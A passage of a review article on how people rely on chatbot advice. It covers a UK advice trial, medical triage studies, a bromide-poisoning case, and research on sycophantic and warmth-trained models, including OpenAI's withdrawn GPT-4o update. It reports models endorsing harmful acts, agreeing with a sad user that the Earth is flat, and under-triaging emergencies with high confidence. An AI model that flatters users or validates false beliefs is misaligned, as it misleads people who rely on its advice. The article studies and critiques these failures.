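People followed advice most often for problems they rated as medium in severity and least often for those they rated as very serious, though even then 62 per cent reported following it. The researchers also used language models to rate the stakes of the advice, meaning how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested action was. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a possible miscalibration, since people did not seem to become more careful when a mistake would have worse consequences.

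This would be worrying if the advice had been bad, but there is little sign that it was. Someone with a serious problem also has more to lose by ignoring good advice. The researchers did not measure how good the advice was, so the trial cannot show over-reliance in either sense. Participants chose their own problems, mostly fairly minor ones, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as leaving a marriage or stopping a medicine.

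The researchers checked every message for harmful advice before the participant saw it, using a small language model trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors. The system replaced each flagged message with a new one. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages by hand, and those they judged potentially harmful made up 0.09 per cent of all the messages GPT-4o had written. The safety instructions did not reduce this rate.

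Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or just under 1 per cent, would have seen at least one such message. This rate is low for a single conversation, but someone who had one conversation a week for a year would have about a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one, if the risk stayed the same and each conversation were independent. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers reviewed only the messages that the filter flagged, and it will have missed some. Because of the filter, the trial could not show whether people would have followed harmful advice as readily as other advice.

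### Well-being after the conversation

Talking to a chatbot about personal problems did not make people feel better than talking to one about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood and health into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared, and both groups were roughly back where they had started. By then, people whose chatbot had their personal information were doing a little better than people whose chatbot did not, but no better than those who had discussed hobbies.

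An average can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted those whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse or passed the threshold for possible clinical concern. About 6 to 8 per cent of people in each condition, including the control, did so. The similar rates suggest that the advice itself didn't make these outcomes more common. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have done without one.

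People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they had not. The same was true for advice about hobbies, where the improvement was, if anything, larger. A likely reason is that people who were ready to make changes were more inclined to act on suggestions and more likely to feel better, whatever the chatbot told them.

The trial tested one conversation with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in a general sample that the researchers had told to treat the advice with caution. Its results are useful evidence about an ordinary person who asks a chatbot about a problem once. They provide little evidence about newer models, and even less about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day or turn to it in a crisis.

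## Chatbots and medical advice for the public

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 34 per cent gave at least one health-related reason for using AI chatbots (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The most common reasons were to get information quickly (28 per cent of all adults) and to work out what was causing a symptom (25 per cent). Low cost was a reason for 22 per cent. Another 15 per cent, or more than two-fifths of those who used chatbots for health, wanted help deciding whether to go to a doctor. Nearly all of these health users found the information at least somewhat helpful.

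When someone asks a chatbot about a symptom, they may leave out something important, the chatbot may give a bad answer, or they may ignore a good answer or believe a bad one. Believing a bad answer is over-reliance. The other failures can do just as much harm, but telling people to trust chatbots less would not prevent them.

### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Oxford, examined the whole process of getting medical advice from a chatbot, with 1,298 participants in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers,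 listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

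The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario. They did much less well in conversation with participants:

| Model | Right course of action, given the full scenario | Relevant condition, given the full scenario | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

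The participants' own answers were worse still. With each of the three models, they named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users named one a third of the time, the control group did so about 47 per cent of the time. Using a chatbot therefore made people worse at working out what might be wrong. It did not significantly change how often they chose the right action, which was about 43 per cent of the time across all participants.

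### How the models' knowledge was lost

Part of the loss came from what participants told the chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant began with only some of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to suggest.

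Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign, so the model may have been right to treat the two messages differently, although the researchers present this as inconsistency. The model should have asked the first participant how the headache started before giving advice, as a doctor would have done.

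An even larger loss came after the chatbots answered. They mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

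Over-reliance cannot be the main explanation for this result. The researchers did not deduct marks for wrong conditions, so a participant who copied everything the chatbot suggested would have been right about 69 per cent of the time. That figure is partly a product of the scoring, since a list of every possible illness would not help anyone decide what to do. Participants probably accepted some bad suggestions, but their main difficulty was telling which of the chatbot's several suggestions mattered. A warning that AI makes mistakes would not have helped them with that, but better questions and a clearer recommendation might have.

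The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and newer models have more medical knowledge. This might not help, because the older models could already name a relevant condition almost every time. The scenarios may also have made the task harder than real life in one respect. Someone with a pain in their side knows where it hurts, whereas participants had to pick the important details out of a page of text that included irrelevant ones.

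Developers who test chatbots on simulated patients could easily miss these problems. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. Its success on a scenario did not predict how well people did on the same one.

### Whether readers notice a bad answer

While the Oxford participants often failed to use good advice, people in an earlier study failed to recognise poor advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, later published in NEJM AI, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each answer. People without medical training then read a selection of the AI's answers and answers by doctors on the site, without knowing who had written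 them.

In the main experiment, 96 people judged 95 per cent of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87 per cent of the low-accuracy ones and 81 per cent of the doctors' answers. They also rated how likely they would be to follow the advice if they were the patient. The average ratings were 4.00 out of 5 for high-accuracy AI answers, 3.85 for low-accuracy ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers, but these differences could be due to chance.

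The "low accuracy" label covered a wide range of answers. An answer could get it if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". Physicians' ratings also depended on whether they knew the source. Three of the original four later rated the doctors' answers too. They could see the sources, and they scored the AI's answers significantly lower. Six other physicians, who did not know the sources, found no significant difference in accuracy. So some of the answers that readers failed to mark down may not have been very bad. The doctors' answers were also short, hasty website replies, some with spelling mistakes, and readers found them harder to understand than the AI's.

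This study supports the conclusion that a wrong medical answer may not look wrong to a reader. Later papers cite it for the stronger claim that patients act on chatbots' medical advice whatever its quality, but its participants were not ill and only stated what they intended to do. Those intentions are still some evidence of behavior, because intentions predicted what people later reported doing in the British trial of personal advice.

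### Emergencies and false alarms

A chatbot can also give bad advice when it has all the facts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

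The chatbot did well on cases of intermediate urgency but badly on the most and least urgent ones. Where a case had a single right answer, it was correct 93 per cent of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77 per cent when the patient should see one within 24 to 48 hours. But it recommended less urgent care than needed in 51.6 per cent of emergencies, and more urgent care than needed in 64.8 per cent of cases in which the patient could safely stay at home.

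The 51.6 per cent error rate for emergencies, which attracted most of the attention, comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The error rate for ketoacidosis alone was 5 out of 32, or 16 per cent. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, the chatbot missed none. The 51.6 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the chatbot would miss an emergency in ordinary use.

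Most false alarms were suggestions to book an appointment that the patient didn't need, and the chatbot never sent such a patient to the emergency department. But it raised false alarms in 95 per cent of these cases when given only symptoms and history, compared with 34 per cent when also given findings such as blood tests. Few people at home have test results, so the higher figure is probably closer to what they would experience.

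The most worrying result concerned suicide, in the case of a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions of the case that described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal blood results, which have no bearing on whether he was in danger.

OpenAI disputed the study's method. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, that the study did not reflect how people typically use it, and that only a limited number of users had access at that point. The researchers did forbid the chatbot to ask questions, and they made it answer with one of four letters.

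Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that the test format strongly affected the results. They could not access ChatGPT Health, so they gave the same cases to six other leading models. With the original instructions, the models chose too low a triage level for the four emergency cases 17 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 50 per cent when the researchers rewrote the cases as patients might describe them and let the models answer freely. It was 21 per cent when the models had to answer the rewritten cases by choosing a letter.

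In every one of the supposed misses behind the 50 per cent figure, the advice amounted to seeing a doctor within a day or two at most. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or the patient could not take one. This was scored as a failure to send the patient to the emergency department. A physician who reviewed some of the answers considered that advice safe, and also disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

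### Whether chatbots ask before they advise

OpenAI's reply assumes that the chatbot asks the right questions and that the patient answers them. The Oxford transcripts cast doubt on the second assumption, and there is also evidence against the first. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models messages from patients who revealed their symptoms in stages, and classified each reply by the main action it recommended. When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19 per cent of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5 per cent.

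Models often do ask questions, but put them where users may miss them. When the researchers told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy, it advised sitting down and sipping water, then gave a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, followed by a list of common causes. Its questions came last, and someone who really was dizzy might not have read that far.

The models also differed greatly in how readily they sent people to a doctor. These are four of the 11, without the extra instruction:

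| Model | Failed to recommend urgent care when the patient needed it | Recommended professional care when it was unnecessary or premature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 34.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 6.5% |

A model can do badly on both caution and convenience, even though the pattern looks like a simple trade-off between them. HuatuoGPT-o1, a healthcare model, failed to recommend urgent care in 86.3 per cent of urgent cases, yet it recommended professional care in 30.9 per cent of cases where the patient didn't need it, or didn't need it yet. Some of the differences between models may also come from the researchers' limit on reply length, which cut off recommendations that came at the end.

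Suppose that 1,000 people ask about a symptom, of whom 20 need urgent care and 700 need no professional care, or none yet. At the rates in the table, Gemini Flash Lite would miss about one of the urgent cases and send about 450 people to a doctor unnecessarily or too soon. Gemini Pro would miss nine and send about 45. Flash Lite would therefore lead to roughly 50 extra appointments for each additional urgent case it caught. That might be worthwhile where appointments are plentiful but not where they are scarce, since needless visits delay care for other people.

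Results vary with the kind of case as well as the model. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested models on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8 per cent of its answers to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 22 per cent. A model's stated confidence does not help users spot such errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots underestimated the urgency of a psychiatric emergency 23 times and reported high confidence each time, as they did in nearly all their other answers.

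### The man who replaced salt with bromide

Experiments with invented patients cannot show actual harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases, describes one of the best-documented real cases. A 60-year-old man went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had used sodium bromide instead, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT.

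Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. The man became increasingly paranoid and saw and heard things that were not there. After he tried to escape from the hospital, doctors held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered during a three-week stay and was still well two weeks after he left.

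The man's doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows what he asked or what answer he got. He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, but his doctors thought the answer had probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning. They judged from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, OpenAI said in 2025 that its safety teams were working to reduce such risks and to train its products to urge users to seek professional advice.

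It is therefore uncertain whether this was over-reliance. If ChatGPT told the man to eat bromide, he followed dangerous advice without checking it. If it gave him a correct answer about cleaning products, he misapplied it, and the failure resembles those in the Oxford study, where chatbots answered without the facts they needed. The idea of avoiding chloride was his own, and he had studied nutrition at college, which may have made him more confident in it. People have also got bromide poisoning in recent years from supplements and sedatives, with no AI involved. The case shows that this kind of harm is possible, but not how common it is.

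### What to compare a chatbot with

Language models do better than doctors on some tests of diagnosis. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which a model working alone beat physicians, including those who could consult a model. These tests usually start from a written case, in which someone has already asked the questions and sorted the answers. A person at home has to do that work before the model's skill at diagnosis can help.

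Many people also cannot see a doctor when they want one. One woman told PBS that she sometimes works 70-hour weeks and uses chatbots to decide whether to take time off for a minor ailment. Hua and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about people's own symptoms became more common in the evening and at night. Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" when access to care is limited.

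Lower-income adults probably have the most trouble paying for a doctor, but in the Pew survey 28 per cent of them used chatbots for health, compared with 48 per cent of upper-income adults. In a February 2026 poll reported by PBS, about eight in ten American adults had sought health information from a doctor or another professional in the past year, and about three in ten from AI.

A fair test would compare using a chatbot with whatever the person would otherwise have done, which might be seeing a doctor the same day, searching the web or waiting until Monday. The Oxford study comes closest to this, and its chatbots gave people no advantage, but the models are now two years old and the patients were imaginary. A better trial would randomly assign people with real symptoms to a current chatbot or to their usual sources. Doctors who did not know each person's group would judge what care that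 person had needed. The researchers would record what people did and how they fared, counting both missed illnesses and needless visits. A trial comparing chatbots with doctors would have to let the doctors question the same patients, and would also have to count any harm from waiting to see a doctor.

Such a trial would need a very large number of people, because emergencies are rare, and safeguards for anyone who got dangerous advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose an easier test. Researchers would write the patient's answers in advance, let the chatbot ask questions, and then score its advice. This would be fairer to the chatbots than a single forced choice, but it would not test what happens when a patient doesn't think to mention that the headache came on suddenly.

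## Warm and flattering chatbots and the impression of care

People who cannot check an adviser's answers often judge them by whether the adviser seems to mean well. This is sensible with other people, because friends who care about you usually think before they advise you and tell you when they are unsure. A chatbot can offer everyone sympathy, encouragement and agreement, and its developer can increase these without improving its advice.

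### Seeing an assistant as a person

In the September 2026 Reddit study by Mao and colleagues, participants who saw the assistant as more like a person also tended to think it more benevolent, even though its manner was the same for everyone. Most participants did not see it as a person. Average agreement with statements such as "The AI assistant feels like a person" was 2.61 out of 7.

Among people who thought the assistant equally intelligent, those who found it one standard deviation more person-like also saw it as 0.34 standard deviations more benevolent on average, but only 0.07 higher in integrity and 0.02 higher in ability. Perceived intelligence was linked most strongly to perceived ability and least to perceived benevolence.

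These are correlations, and some participants may have seen the assistant as person-like because they already felt it was on their side. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone relied on it. Researchers have to vary the signs of care and measure whether people follow the advice to find out whether those signs make them follow it.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

An adviser can seem to be on someone's side simply by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in Science, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used three kinds of message:

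- In 3,027 general requests for advice, people who replied endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was higher by 48.
- In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, the community had ruled against the poster every time. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.
- In 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

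The paper's best-known figure, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is easy to misread as a relative increase. It appears to be the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47). If so, the models endorsed about 87 per cent of the actions in the general requests, more than twice the human rate.

The rates also leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 general requests got a reply clear enough to count. If a chatbot usually lays out the options without taking a view, its rate would therefore reflect only the minority of replies in which it takes one.

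The choice of human baseline has drawn more criticism. Maier and colleagues object that the human data came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people expect to argue. The human rate for the disputes was zero because the researchers kept only posts that the community had condemned. The posters' own friends would probably have defended some of them.

Cheng and colleagues report that their result held when they used the judgements of online crowd workers instead. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in Science, they concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. They chose strangers with no stake in the dispute because many users regard AI as a neutral source. It is still unclear whether chatbots agree with people more than close friends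 do.

The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues is a fairer comparison because the AI and human advisers had the same task and similar instructions. The researchers classified the conversations with prompts from the Science paper, and the AI advisers still affirmed the user's choice more often than the human advisers did (87 per cent against 47). The way people respond on Reddit therefore does not fully explain the difference. But keeping some of one's own lottery prize is not wrong, so the experiment cannot show that chatbots excuse bad behaviour more readily than people do.

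It also shows that the more participants felt an adviser had agreed with them, the less manipulative they found it, so users may not object. The correlation was about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers.

### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

To find out what such replies do to people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined that they were in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. These are the estimated effects of approval compared with disapproval, in points on scales from 1 to 7:

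| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

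The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which makes sense because they knew far more than the chatbot about what had happened. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply from the chatbot, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after an approving one. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

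Whether the adviser took their side affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a friendly tone made no significant difference. People also thought an adviser that agreed with them was more competent, even though the adviser had given no evidence of skill. They rated a reply more highly when told it came from a human, but this did not change how approval affected them. Like the investors who preferred human advisers, these participants thought less of AI advice but were still influenced by it.

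People do not easily recognise this kind of approval. According to a news article on the research (Stanford, 2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When a user asked whether he had been wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Some participants in the experiments called models "objective" or "fair" when the models had merely echoed their views.

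An important gap in the experiments is that everyone received advice. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. The results therefore cannot show whether approval made people more stubborn than they would have been on their own, or disapproval made them less so. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some of the people who became less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology.

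In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting a share price. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without AI, while others talked to an ordinary chatbot, or to one instructed to be more sycophantic, before deciding.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the gap between users who leaned in opposite directions narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no AI, which suggests that users did not simply absorb this slant. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap narrowed less but was not significantly wider than with no chatbot.

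This is probably because the chatbots also gave people useful information. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made participants more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so that only an unusual amount misleads them.

This is good evidence that a flattering chatbot need not make decisions more extreme, but it is weaker evidence about quarrels. On probability or the stock market, a chatbot can give the user information they lack, and that can outweigh its bias toward the user. When two sisters quarrel and one of them asks a chatbot about it, all its information about the quarrel comes from her.

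### Training a model to be warm

Warmth doesn't require flattery, since a doctor can deliver bad news kindly, but training a model to be warm may also make it more agreeable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style meant to keep the same content, and trained the models further on the rewritten conversations. They then compared the original and warm versions on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

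The warm versions gave more wrong answers. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describe particular models and kinds of message.)

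The gap between the warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one of the paper's examples, a user says he feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one offers sympathy and tells him he is right.

The researchers tested whether warmth itself caused the higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but this explained little of the increase in errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, the change in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 13, so further training does not by itself make a model less accurate.

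Ibrahim and colleagues think that the models pick up a human habit from their training text, where warm language often goes with avoiding contradiction. A model that learns one may learn the other. The loss of accuracy would then be a side effect of how the models were trained, and a warm model would not have to be less accurate. A developer could train a model on replies that stay warm while disagreeing with the user, but the experiment did not test this.

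A less accurate adviser needs more checking. In the earlier example of a £1,000 mistake, adding 7.4 percentage points to a 10 per cent error rate would raise the most a check is worth from £50 to £87. The next question is whether people check a warm chatbot more, or whether its manner reassures them.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, May 2026) compared warm and neutral chatbot answers in a study of 199 people, who answered six difficult factual questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. The warm version contained the same information as the neutral one, but it opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

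Warmth had no reliable effect on whether people checked, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect. Checking depended mostly on personal habit. Eighty-two people consulted a source other than AI for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

Warmth did affect whether people agreed with the chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth adds to over-reliance by nudging uncertain people to accept wrong answers. But the odds of accepting a right answer were also nearly twice as high, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it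 was right or wrong, as explanations did in the used-car study. Warmth did not significantly change how many questions participants got right.

This effect is tentative because the sample was modest and most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so the experiment compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. If both this result and the one on training hold up, a warm chatbot would make more mistakes, and its users would accept more of them without checking more.

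### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Developers can build a flattering chatbot without intending to. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

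OpenAI blamed the problem on having "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users' "thumbs up" ratings had carried too much weight in training.

Training on people's ratings makes a model more likely to produce replies like those they rated highly. If people rate replies that agree with them slightly higher, each round of training makes agreement slightly more common, even if nobody at the company wants it. Participants in the Science experiments rated approving replies as better, by about 9 to 15 per cent in two of the three experiments. Users can also give a thumbs up within seconds, while the consequences of bad advice may take months to appear, and developers seldom learn of them.

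OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret advice they liked at first. It would help less when they never find out it was bad, or when the advice harms the other person in a quarrel.

Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, because users prefer and return to models that flatter them. The withdrawal suggests that users will accept only so much flattery, since their complaints made OpenAI act within days. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. When the researchers sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, they found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic than older ones. Users may want a chatbot that agrees with them a good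 deal, but not so much that they notice.

Users may also object when a company takes away a manner they like. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) report in *Digital Companionship* that when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, user complaints led the company to bring it back for a time and to try to make its successor, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier". In April, user complaints had pushed OpenAI towards less flattery. GPT-4o's manner has since become an issue in lawsuits over the deaths of some users.

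### How warmth helps people ask for help

There is a good case for some warmth, because an adviser can help only with problems people tell it about. In the Oxford experiment on medical advice, many participants left out facts the chatbot needed. People may say even less about drinking, debt or thoughts of suicide if they expect a cold reply.

In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci review evidence that signs of empathy make people more willing to engage with a chatbot, perhaps especially on sensitive health topics. Perceived empathy and trust may also keep people using mental health chatbots. This matters because people in a crisis often give up after one attempt to get help, and a reply that lists emergency numbers may be correct but still end the conversation.

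Interviews with users support this to some extent. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) interviewed 24 people who regularly turned to AI for emotional support and collected their diaries and chat transcripts. Most said they had fewer social and privacy concerns with a chatbot than with other people. They also valued its speed and constant availability, so it is unclear how much they would have confided in a chatbot that was equally available but less kind. The researchers cite another study in which people with severe social anxiety came to trust AI because it seemed empathetic and did not judge them, while inaccuracy and poor memory limited the trust of people with milder symptoms.

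Warmth can also backfire when a chatbot is unhelpful. Branch and Covaci describe a vaccination chatbot whose supportive phrasing made people feel less free to decide for themselves when it often failed to answer their questions. The results on warmth training suggest a more serious problem. The warm models lost the most accuracy when users said they were sad, and a kind manner may encourage users to say so.

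### Whether simulated care is deceptive

Some people object to a chatbot's sympathy even when its advice is good. "I'm sorry you're carrying so much" normally expresses a feeling, and on the usual view a chatbot has none. A chatbot also loses nothing if its advice is bad. A friend who urges you to leave your husband may spend the next year helping you move house and listening to you cry, and will think harder about the advice for that reason.

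Baier's account of trust as reliance on another's goodwill gives this objection some support. Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular walk. If they had believed he took it for their sake, they could still have told the time by it, but they would have been wrong about his motives and probably hurt to find out. Someone who confides in a chatbot because it seems to care may be making the same mistake about something much more important to them than the time.

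The opposing view is that care requires only reliable concern for a person's interests. A nurse at the end of a long shift may feel nothing for a patient and still speak kindly, and few people would call her a liar. The patient needs her to notice if the dose is wrong. On this view, a chatbot that asks the right questions, admits when it is unsure and gives unwelcome answers when they are true is looking after its user, whether or not it feels anything. The chatbot has no stake in the outcome, but its developer can have one if bad advice drives away customers or leads to lawsuits.

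Whether a chatbot's sympathy deceives users depends largely on what they believe about it. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, an app sold as a companion, and interviewed 30. They found that people formed deep attachments to chatbots while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities. If these users do not think that the chatbot has feelings, its sympathy has not given them a false belief. But Volpato and colleagues suggest that personal, positive language discourages people from remembering that they are talking to a machine. Someone could say in a survey that a chatbot has no feelings and still forget this while talking to it. Both studies recruited people who already used chatbots a lot, so the findings may not apply to people who are put off by simulated care.

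If care means dependable concern for someone's interests, a chatbot's caring manner is misleading unless it comes with that concern. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, the warmer models were less dependable, especially for people who were sad. Even someone who sees nothing wrong with simulated feeling therefore has reason to object to those models, because their manner suggests that they will look after the user better when they actually do it worse.

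Branch and Covaci propose comparing what a warm reply leads people to expect with what the system can do, a test that avoids the question of feelings. They had GPT-5.2 answer three imaginary users in both a warm and a neutral style. The warm reply to someone in despair who does not want to call anyone offers to "stay with you in this conversation", which may suggest continuing companionship that the system cannot provide. The warm reply to a confused man who thinks the chatbot sounds like his daughter explains that it is not her, but he may take in the kindness and miss the correction. These are interpretations of invented cases, and nobody has tested whether users react this way.

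The third user has had an application rejected and asks a public service's chatbot to explain. The warm version starts by saying it is sorry the user has to deal with this. It sounds like an ally, although it represents the institution that rejected the application. The neutral version asks for the rejection notice and offers to find the stated reason, the deadline and the ways to appeal. Branch and Covaci suggest that for such a chatbot, honesty about whom it represents may be a form of care.

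## Lawsuits and usage data on harm from long chatbot conversations

The British trial of personal advice tested a single 20-minute conversation. The most serious harms that people blame on chatbots followed weeks or months of use, and most public information about them comes from lawsuits. A complaint gives one side's account, and the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which parts of the conversations to quote. The two best-known suits concern teenagers who died by suicide.

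### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died in California in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The amended complaint they filed in October includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Altman face amended California complaint over suicide* (2025).

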